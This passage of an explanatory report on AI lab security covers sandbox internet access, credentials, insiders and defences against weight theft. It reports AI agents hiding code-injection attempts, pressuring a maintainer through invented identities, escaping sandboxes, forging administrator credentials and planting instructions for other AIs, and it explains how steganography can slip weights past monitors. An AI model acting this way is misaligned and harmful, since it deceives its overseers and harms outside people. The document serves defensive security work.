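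SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* says Meta reported similar incidents, and links both companies' cases to tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. ETV Bharat also names Google as an affected company. Developers who use the same outside tester are exposed to the same configuration errors, because a developer's own network rules cover only the tests it runs itself. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic paused its external cyber tests, then resumed them with hardened sandboxes and stricter requirements for third parties. In October, tests by Trajectory Labs again raised the question of how much internet access an evaluation should have.

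The UK's AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access in July 2026, when it compared a new cyber range with an existing one using seven models in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a capable human attacker would, and it also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents worked in virtual machines, and none tried to break out of them.

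In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The open internet had become a shared service, like OpenAI's package mirror, that connected sandboxes meant to be separate.

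The most serious actions came from an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

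AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI admits that it had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

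All the worst behaviour AISI describes required sending something to an outside site, such as a code change, a message, a file or an account registration. Downloading tools mostly requires only receiving data. Allowing only downloads from a few sites would probably have prevented most of the incident while still serving AISI's purpose in opening internet access. An ordinary list of approved sites would have been less effective because it would probably have included GitHub, where the agent made its most serious attempt.

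### How much access to restore

OpenAI chose the stricter remedy, announcing the offline approach on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed on 18 November that frontier training would have no live internet access. Sandboxes with restricted permissions, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries are meant to enforce this. Agents can also communicate only with approved partners.

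OpenAI says it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". This is a *security invariant*, a property that must hold at all times, but the word "arbitrary" makes its scope unclear. A few name lookups to a chatbot are arguably not arbitrary access, although OpenAI considered them serious enough to stop training. A stricter invariant would be that nothing a training workload does can cause traffic to leave the environment. This would be easier to test, since a single outgoing packet would violate it, but harder to maintain, because even metrics services would have to stay inside.

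The rule is also limited in scope. OpenAI considers the internet unnecessary for training and most testing, but some tests may still need it. Once a model is in use inside the company, employees can give it broader internet access, along with access to code and internal systems. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's alignment, system safeguards and live monitoring. According to Business Standard, the training ban will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate, so the company will decide when to lift it.

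AISI tightened its limits on internet access without banning it completely. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges, where it wants to keep as much realism as possible. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default for these tests. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its more secure test environment and the remaining work. Anthropic's position is closer to OpenAI's. Madhyamam reports that Anthropic temporarily removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

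The two remedies suit different kinds of work, and the case for a complete ban is much stronger in training than in testing. Training involves far more runs than a test like AISI's, and because it rewards success, it may strengthen a model's habit of getting online to complete tasks. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards this way before July. A short test doesn't change the model, and a small team can watch 122 runs closely, although AISI did not do so in July.

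A ban on internet access for workloads is also less drastic than an *air gap*, the physical separation of a whole data centre from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that an air gap would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it. Without an air gap, researchers can still connect from their offices, so a route remains through their laptops and the files they take out. That route is slower and involves people, but a developer still has to include it in the graph.

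### What offline tests lose

A test without internet access may underestimate a model's abilities. Real attackers can download tools, read recent security notices and look up unfamiliar systems, and a model that cannot do so may fail a task it would otherwise complete. The developer might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Training without internet access also leaves agents less skilled, since TecnoAndroid notes that browsing the web helps them improve considerably.

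How much realism a test loses without internet access depends on what the model needs. Local copies of packages can supply most tools, and cached pages can supply most reference material. Testers have to simulate live services that respond to the model and people it might deceive, and the simulations may be crude. But this kind of access let the agents in AISI's test approach real people who had not agreed to take part, so realism is not a good enough reason to keep it.

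Simulation can still reveal dangerous behaviour. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Attacks of this kind had surprised AISI on the live internet in July. It remains unclear whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a simulation, and AISI cannot yet say how far Mythos 5 believed that its July targets were real. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent in a sandbox worked out the institute's name and part of its research history, so testers shouldn't assume that a model knows only what they tell it.

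Live internet access can also make a test less accurate, because a model might use a search engine to find published solutions to an older test without breaking into anything. An offline test with well-chosen materials may therefore measure attack skill better than a realistic test in which the model can look up the answer.

Testers can estimate how much working offline lowers a model's score by recording every request that the offline copy could not answer. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, and in six of the failures it requested a missing package or page. Live access might have raised its score to about 66. This estimate could be too low if the model detected that it was offline and made fewer requests. The record also gives testers a list of materials to add before they repeat the test.

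Anyone requesting live internet access should explain why neither a stored copy nor a simulation would do. If the reason is good, the test should run on dedicated machines and connect through a relay that permits only the necessary sites and operations. Access should expire when the test ends, and someone should watch the runs as they happen. Write access should be limited to outside sites whose owners have agreed to the test.

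## Limiting credentials, internal access and insiders

A test workload with no route to the internet still has to log in to the package store, the results storage and anything else its task requires. Its credentials determine how much an intruder can do inside the environment. Staff also have credentials, usually with much wider rights, and revoking their access does not remove what they already know.

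### From one token to the whole cluster

Programs commonly prove their identity with a *token*, a string of characters that a login service issues and that the program attaches to each request. A typical token contains its holder's name, a list of rights and an expiry time. The login service signs the token with a secret *signing key*. The service that receives a request checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the rights cover the request. It usually doesn't check who is sending the token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires.

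A stolen token's rights determine what the thief can do next. A token that can only be used to download packages is of little use elsewhere, but one that grants read access to a store of secrets exposes every credential in it, and each of those gives access to another service with its own rights. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from such a store.

Suppose that each stolen credential leads, on average, to *r* more. If *r* is below 1, the theft eventually stops, after an average of 1/(1 − *r*) credentials, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the theft can keep growing until it covers the network. A modest cut in everyone's access rights can therefore make a large difference. But a few credentials open hundreds of others, far more than the average, and a developer should find and restrict those first.

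Losing the signing key is worse than losing any token. Whoever has the key can write a token with any name, rights and expiry date, and every service that trusts the key will accept it. Short expiry times don't help because the thief chooses them. The developer has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one. One of OpenAI's models forged an administrator credential this way in July. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite earlier break-ins of this kind at Comodo and DigiNotar, two companies that vouched for the identity of websites.

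### A shared credential and a one-hour token

A hypothetical developer runs 1,000 tests at once. In one design, all the tests share a credential that lasts 90 days and can read from and write to the package store, the results storage and the log collector. In the other, each test gets its own token, which expires after an hour and can only download from the package store. A thief copies one credential at a random moment. The table assumes that the thief makes 320 attempts an hour, the rate that agents averaged on their busiest day at Hugging Face.

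| | Shared credential, 90 days | Token for one run, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left | 45 days | 30 minutes |
| Attempts before it expires | About 346,000 | 160 |
| What it opens | Three services, to read and write | One service, to download |
| Effect on other tests | The thief can read and alter all their results | None |
| What the logs show | That one of 1,000 tests sent the request | Which test's token the thief used |
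| Cost of cancelling it | All 1,000 tests stop until they get a new one | One test stops |

The last row matters during an incident, because staff will hesitate to cancel a credential if that stops everyone's work.

The one-hour limit does much less against the model under test, because that model receives a fresh token every hour for as long as its run lasts. Only the token's narrow rights restrain it. An AI agent can also do a lot in an hour. In June, OpenAI's agents took 22 minutes to use administrator access to create two new administrator accounts. A run's token must therefore never allow its holder to create accounts, issue tokens or change permissions. Otherwise, a thief could turn an hour's access into permanent access.

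Short-lived tokens also make the service that issues them more important. The service has to identify the run requesting a token. The safest way is for the scheduler that started the run to confirm its identity, which avoids storing a lasting secret in the sandbox. The issuing service needs especially careful testing. OpenAI's agents first became administrators of the package mirror through a flaw in its function for renewing credentials.

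### Controls that make theft less useful

RAND's baseline controls include secret managers for the keys that programs use, multifactor login, and rights assigned by role. Test runs also need separate identities, because a thousand runs that share a role and a login look like one user. A service can then keep each run's files apart and refuse a token that arrives from another run's machine. The service must also refuse anonymous requests, which let OpenAI's agents keep exchanging messages without the shared login.

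For staff, the weak point is often the login page. An attacker can trick someone into typing both a password and a one-time code into a fake page, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that slightly more advanced trickery defeats the most common multifactor systems. A hardware key, a small device that the employee plugs in or taps, prevents this. It uses a secret that never leaves the device to sign a response that works only for the real site's address. The key protects only the login, so malware on the employee's laptop can still copy the token that the browser receives afterwards. Those tokens should therefore also be short-lived.

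*Just-in-time access* limits what a stolen staff account can do. An engineer normally has no administrator rights, requests them for a task and loses them when it ends. If the engineer needs them for four hours a month, the account has them about half a percent of the time. A thief who controls the account can also request the rights, so somebody else has to check the request.

If an action needs approval from two people, one stolen account or one disloyal employee is no longer enough to carry it out, provided that the second person really looks at the request. Someone who approves fifty requests a day probably won't, so the rule should cover only a few actions, such as replacing a signing key, granting lasting administrator rights or copying the most sensitive files. An intruder with administrator rights might also create a second account and approve its own request. This is a realistic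 danger, since OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The list of approvers should be kept in a system that the administrators concerned can't change, and each approval should require someone to touch a hardware key, which a program can't do.

Cryptography can enforce the same rule without relying on an access list. In a *threshold* scheme, the developer divides a signing key into, say, five shares and requires any three to produce a signature, so a thief with only one or two shares cannot sign anything.

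A program that uses a signing key all day can't wait for three people to approve each signature. The developer can keep the key in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request but doesn't release the key. An intruder who takes over the connected machine can then request signatures only until the defenders shut them out. At OpenAI, such a device would probably have stopped agents from taking the mirror's key. It would not have stopped them from requesting administrator tokens while they controlled the mirror, unless the device or a separate service had refused to sign such tokens.

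Some credentials are already public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quote an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. At that rate, a company whose staff publish 200 changes a day would expose about one secret daily. Agents found usable Hugging Face credentials in public places in May and July. Developers should scan code and datasets before publication and keep searching public sites afterwards. When they find a credential, they have to cancel it, because deleting the file doesn't remove copies others have made.

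### What staff could see at OpenAI

In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation based on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said some employees had been warning the company's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

They mainly complained that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and in Slack. The repository was dense and confusing, which may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. Three of them also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security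 of internal tools such as sandboxes, which employees often modified for their own work.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the large repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One of the five agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. Much of the criticism may therefore describe past practice.

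A break-in in July suggests that the repository was still a problem in 2026. Hacktron AI, a security company, says three of its researchers used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems that included the repository. Because staff had wide access, a few of their accounts were enough to give outsiders wide access too. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

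In late October, the security company Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models to test its defences.

### Two insider cases

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, is the clearest proven case of insider theft at an AI company. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged him with moving AI trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages. Copying so many files leaves records a company can look for.

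The allegations at OpenAI involve conversations instead. On 30 September 2026, an employee found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI reported it to the FBI, and on 9 October agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company.

Prosecutors allege that he planted the recorder around 28 September and had no permission to enter the room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), investigators say cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near the room about six times that month. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Prosecutors did not say in the complaint what he wanted to do with any recordings. Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that the data on the device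 was encrypted.

Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that prosecutors described frequent contact between a former OpenAI engineer and a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project. His lawyers pointed out that he had been a permanent US resident since 2020, and said that electronic devices found in his home monitored heating, water use and a cat's litter box. A judge refused him bail on 19 October. On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

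OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Even if that is right, someone can learn how a training method works by recording executives talking about it, without needing the source code.

Prosecutors also allege that he used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms and their calendars, and to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Any employee might have a good reason to ask one of these questions, but an assistant makes it easy to combine the answers. If it can read files that the employee can't, it may also reveal restricted work. It should search using only the employee's access permissions and keep a record of the questions.

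### Why know-how is harder to confine than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study of algorithmic know-how on 20 July, about ten weeks before the recorder was found. They list 44 ways to steal it, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are poisoning data so that a model leaks secrets, exploiting former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, watching or listening from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. Their examples include hidden recorders in conference rooms.

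Training methods are harder to contain than model weights. A developer can keep a weight file on a few servers, count its copies and limit how fast data leaves. A training method exists in code, design documents and chats among colleagues, so protecting the code alone isn't enough. The developer also can't confine the method to one server, because engineers need to understand it to use it. Employees who leave take that knowledge with them, perhaps without realising that it was secret.

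RAND's answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people, and few machines, hold all of it. The study sets five levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights:

| Level | How the developer divides knowledge | Some other measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special division | Intrusion detection | Minimal |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Exit procedures for leavers, security training | Minimal |
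| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of members | Just-in-time access, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Two-person access, travel rules, no externally hosted coding assistants | Changes how the company operates |
| 5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments | Isolated buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, even in an emergency |

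A company can choose different levels for different assets, for example level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, whom RAND consulted mainly through a workshop in May 2025. The experts considered human spying the most serious threat. Most were security specialists, and only one worked in AI research, so the study is probably more reliable about threats than about how the measures would affect a research team.

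None of the 44 methods describes a model that takes secrets on its own initiative, although the researchers tracked that possibility in the workshop discussions. Compartments restrain a model because an agent working with one team's access rights can read only that team's code. Travel rules and confidentiality agreements don't restrain a model, so compartments are the part of RAND's scheme most useful against both a spy and a model under test.

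### The cost to research

Will DePue, who left OpenAI's research staff in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. OpenAI has since accepted some loss of speed, moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to one person quoted by Reuters.

RAND's experts agreed that the strictest measures would protect secrets but be expensive, and disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary.

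A rough calculation can weigh the benefit of compartmentalizing research against the delay it causes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A secret method that halves it again is therefore worth about eight months of general progress. Compartments that slow research by 10 percent delay a developer by a little over a month each year, so they are worthwhile only if they protect at least one such method every six or seven years. This estimate probably overstates the value of secrecy, because rivals often discover a method themselves.

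Monitoring staff reduces trust. Suppose a company of 5,000 people has one spy, and its monitoring software flags 90 percent of spies and 1 percent of everyone else. The software will flag about 50 innocent people, so each alert has roughly a 2 percent chance of being right. Managers who treat an alert as evidence of guilt will mostly accuse loyal colleagues. Monitoring a few sensitive actions, such as bulk downloads, would raise fewer false alarms than scoring everyone's general behaviour.

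OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because researchers find new ideas by combining other people's. A sensible compromise would be to restrict the newest training methods to the researchers who need them and leave older or widely known techniques open to all.

Compartments can also hide danger, because stricter secrecy would make a warning more likely to stay within one team, as OpenAI's first sighting of the message board did. Warnings about a model's behaviour should therefore reach the security team whichever compartment they come from. Staff who report them also need protection from punishment for breaking a secrecy rule, and RAND includes whistleblower protection starting at level 2.

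## Keeping model weights from being copied

A model's weights, unlike a training method, are too large for anyone to memorise. A thief has to use a machine to copy them and then get the copy out of the developer's control. The developer can hinder both steps.

Nobody can recall model weights once they leak. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

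### Where the weights lie unencrypted

Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit between machines. However, an accelerator needs the unencrypted weights to run the model, so some system has to decrypt them first.

| Stage | What happens to the weights | Where they normally lie unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Many accelerators each hold part of the model, adjust it and exchange results | Accelerator memory, the links between accelerators, and host memory while a checkpoint is being saved |
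| Storage | Servers keep the checkpoints | Nowhere, if the developer encrypts the files and keeps the keys elsewhere |
| Testing and research | A job loads a checkpoint, and researchers run, retrain or inspect it | Accelerator and host memory, plus any working copies that researchers make |
| Serving | Many servers, often in several data centres, each load a copy | Accelerator and host memory on every server |

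When a test starts, the storage server sends the encrypted checkpoint to a host, the ordinary computer that controls the accelerators. The host usually fetches the key, decrypts the checkpoint in its own memory and passes the weights to the accelerators. An intruder who controls the host can read the decrypted weights from memory without seeing the key, however strong the storage encryption is.

Model weights are harder to protect during research than when serving customers because research work varies more. A server for customers only has to take in text and return text, but a researcher may want to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow task) or trace how its internal numbers produce an answer. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals gives users the full weights.

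To copy its own weights, a model under test would normally have to escape from its sandbox and then find a credential or a flaw that gave it access to the weight storage or a host. OpenAI's agents took about that many steps on 19 July to gain administrator rights over a cluster that supported virtual machines. On a cluster that also loads weights, the same rights might well be enough to read them.

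### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND compiled 38 ways to steal weights and found real attacks, or close parallels, for most of them.

| Group | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting an unpatched flaw; using a zero-day |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee; using an exposed password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | A back door in a login product; a stolen secret that the system relies on |
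| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A wrong setting; a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; imitating a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions; wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Malicious code in software that the developer uses |
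| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting a spy hired |

Each group of routes can offer an independent path to the weights, so strong defenses against one don't make up for weak defenses against another. Eight of the routes are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, but others are cheap. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

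Software can carry out most of the 15 routes in the first four groups by itself, so AI attackers increase the threat from these routes the most. RAND's experts largely agreed on how feasible these routes were, but their 2024 scores were for single operations against an average technology company with basic security. An attacker whose agents make hundreds of attempts an hour, as they did at Hugging Face, will probably do better than those scores suggest.

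### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

Every extra copy of the weights is another target. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies is exposed is about 63 percent. Starting at SL2, RAND recommends that developers either prevent stray copies or regularly search the network for them. At SL3, weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy.

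RAND also suggests limiting how many people can access the weights. At SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy them, 50 to work directly with them on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them with limited output. The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some said weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

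Narrower interfaces reduce this conflict, because more people can use a model safely if they can't read its weights. RAND offers three designs:

- Researchers call a few functions that the security team has checked. For fine-tuning, one function could run inputs through the model and return the results, and another could carry correction signals back through it.
- Researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server limits how much data comes out.
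- Researchers work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

The first design takes more care than it seems to. Even a function that returns only one chosen weight can leak the model, because a program can call it a trillion times. Letting an engineer define how the system scores the model's answers is also dangerous, since the engineer can write a "score" that reveals weights. The second design suits AI agents that write their own experiments, because nobody has to approve each program in advance, but its safety depends entirely on the output limit.

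### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of a chip, so that even someone with full control of the host can't read it. It depends on *attestation*, a procedure in which a chip proves what software it has loaded before it receives any secrets. For model weights, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the accelerator.
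2. When the accelerator starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
3. It signs the fingerprints with its identity key and sends them to the developer's key service.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints are on an approved list.
5. If both checks succeed, the service sends the key for the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
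6. The accelerator decrypts the weights in memory that the host can't read.

If an intruder alters the software, its fingerprint changes and the service won't send the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the host's main processor. A flaw in that processor could undermine the accelerator's protection. Commercial products also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so they offer no guarantee against someone who can open the machine.

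Attestation shows which program a chip has loaded, but not whether the program is safe. An approved program with a bug can still leak weights. Approved operations can also leak them in combination, for example if one copies a block of memory and the next sends that block to the host as a "result". Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The chip's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or many small operations could be merged into larger ones that engineers have checked as a whole. They list as an open question whether both are feasible for real workloads.

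### How long a copy takes

Frontier weights are so large that a slow connection is a useful defence. The time to copy them is

copying time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), an ordinary speed inside a data centre, copying it out takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), it takes about 93 days.

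But a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work well with each parameter rounded to four bits (half a byte), and part of a model may be useful by itself. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The table applies this assumption to the same model and adds a much stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND gives as an example.

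| What the thief copies | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1,000 gigabytes (GB) | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 285 years |
| Four-bit version, 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 143 years |
| RAND's planning size, 100 GB | 13 minutes | 9 days | 29 years |

The limit has to cover all channels together, because ten connections of 1 Mbit/s each would let out 100 GB in less than a day. One of RAND's examples instead limits each approved researcher to 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One researcher would need more than eight years to remove 100 GB, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months. RAND's other example, a total of less than 1 percent of the weights per year, is far safer because it allows less than 10 GB a year for this model.

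Limiting transfer speed gives defenders more time to notice a theft, so the right limit depends on how quickly they detect problems. OpenAI's agents left files on the package mirror from 20 April until responders took it offline on 5 July. In those 76 days, a 1 Mbit/s connection could carry about 820 GB. To keep a thief from taking 100 GB in that time, a developer would have to limit the total transfer speed to about 0.12 Mbit/s.

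The bandwidth limit must also hold during an attack. An intruder with administrator rights can rewrite a software rule, so RAND requires hardware to enforce the limit from SL4 up. A slow physical link stays slow whatever the intruder does to the computers behind it, as long as no faster link exists.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting outbound data. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both views can be right about different systems. A checkpoint store rarely needs to send out large amounts of data quickly, whereas a busy public service has to send data out all day. When staff need to move a whole model out of the store, they can use an encrypted disk.

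### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers a service that sends its users 1,000 GB a day. An intruder who controlled the servers and filled all that traffic with weights could copy out a one-terabyte model in about a day. Limiting outgoing traffic to 1 Mbit/s would prevent this, but would also cut the service to about 1 percent of its normal traffic.

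Long strings of numbers in the answers would be easy to spot, so a careful thief would use *steganography*, which hides data inside something that looks normal. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, a compromised server can write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer can then read the bits, and a filter that looks for strange text won't detect them.

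The server's random choices come from a starting number called a seed. A second, trusted server that has the seed, the prompt and the answer can work out which token the first server should have picked at each step. This takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because the second server can process the finished text in one pass.

But honest servers sometimes produce mismatched tokens too, because accelerators can add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, which changes the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four open-weight models and found these honest mismatches on 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens. Between 41 and 87 percent of complete answers contained at least one, so an operator can't raise an alarm at every mismatch.

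For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check cuts the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of honest cases. The theft that took one day would then take more than 200 days. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can halve this slowdown, to about 100 times, with specially written prompts.

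Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a way to decide when to raise an alarm. Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer. Mismatches where the tokens were not close to a tie count most, since rounding rarely explains them. Suppose honest servers produce such a mismatch in 10 percent of answers. At the largest step the method allows, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a clean one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If an attack causes such mismatches in half of all answers, the score typically passes 200 after ten or eleven answers.

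In their tests, the monitor caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An alarm rule based on the method of Rinberg and colleagues, who had not specified how to combine evidence over time, missed all those attackers and flagged all the honest traffic.

An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can see where the near-ties fall and hide data only there. The monitor caught this attack on one model at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but did not catch it within 250 answers on another, even at 0.030. A busy service sends 250 answers very quickly, and longer monitoring might catch more, but only if the attack produces suspicious answers at a higher rate than the monitor accepts as honest.

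Even an undetected leak of this size is slow. If a token takes about four bytes, 1,000 GB of daily traffic is 250 billion tokens, and 0.03 bits per token comes to a little under 1 GB a day. The full terabyte would take almost three years to leak, though RAND's planning size of 100 GB would take about three and a half months. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit into about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers. Servers that produce text should therefore hold as few keys as possible, since checking their output won't stop a key from leaking.

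All three papers are about compromised servers. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't help if the model itself writes out its weights as part of a genuine answer. A model can't normally read its own weights, but one with access to weight files for its research could try to do this.

### Imitation without theft

Someone can get some of a model's value without copying its weights by asking it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called *distillation*. RAND includes it among its 38 routes, but most of the measures above don't prevent it, because the weights stay encrypted in storage and the model answers questions as it normally would.

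Limits on outgoing data also do little to stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 GB, which a 1 Mbit/s connection can send in nine hours. The imitator gets less than someone who steals the weights, because the result is a different model that has learned from a sample of the original's behaviour. Training it also takes chips, skill and usually another model to start from.

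RAND's defence, starting at SL3, is to limit how many requests each account can make, look for unusual patterns and block suspected attempts. Monitoring has to combine requests across accounts, because an imitator can spread them among many. For an unreleased model, the accounts to watch belong to employees, outside testers and internal agents. Any of these accounts could make a million requests without looking unusual if nobody has defined a normal level of use.

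### The draft SL5 standard

A cross-industry task force published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard*, version 0.1, in March 2026. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on preparations that take years, such as those involving buildings and chips.

The standard is an *overlay* on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. For each control it covers, it reprints the government's text and adds what SL5 requires. For example, the catalogue requires organisations to prevent data theft and test for it, and the overlay adds that hardware must limit how fast data can leave. Companies that already use the catalogue can see what they would have to change. Later versions will build on the rules for the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6.

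Thiergart and colleagues put all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, *weight enclaves* hold the systems that need the weights. Each enclave must fit within one facility and runs only code that staff have tested and signed, so nobody can type in commands and experiment there. When a model designs and runs research experiments, its code runs in confined machines outside the enclave.

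That separation makes sense against a capable adversary because it keeps the weights away from where a model can run untested code. But it makes some work much harder. Anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues admit might rule out training one model across several sites. They also rely on the weights being much larger than the useful output. To keep that output small, they suggest summarising results inside the enclave or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out.

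The other main requirements fall into three areas:

- *Facilities.* The buildings follow ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, double-door entrances, shielding against radio emissions and no wireless devices. Racks in the enclaves need their own shielding, partly because an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages.
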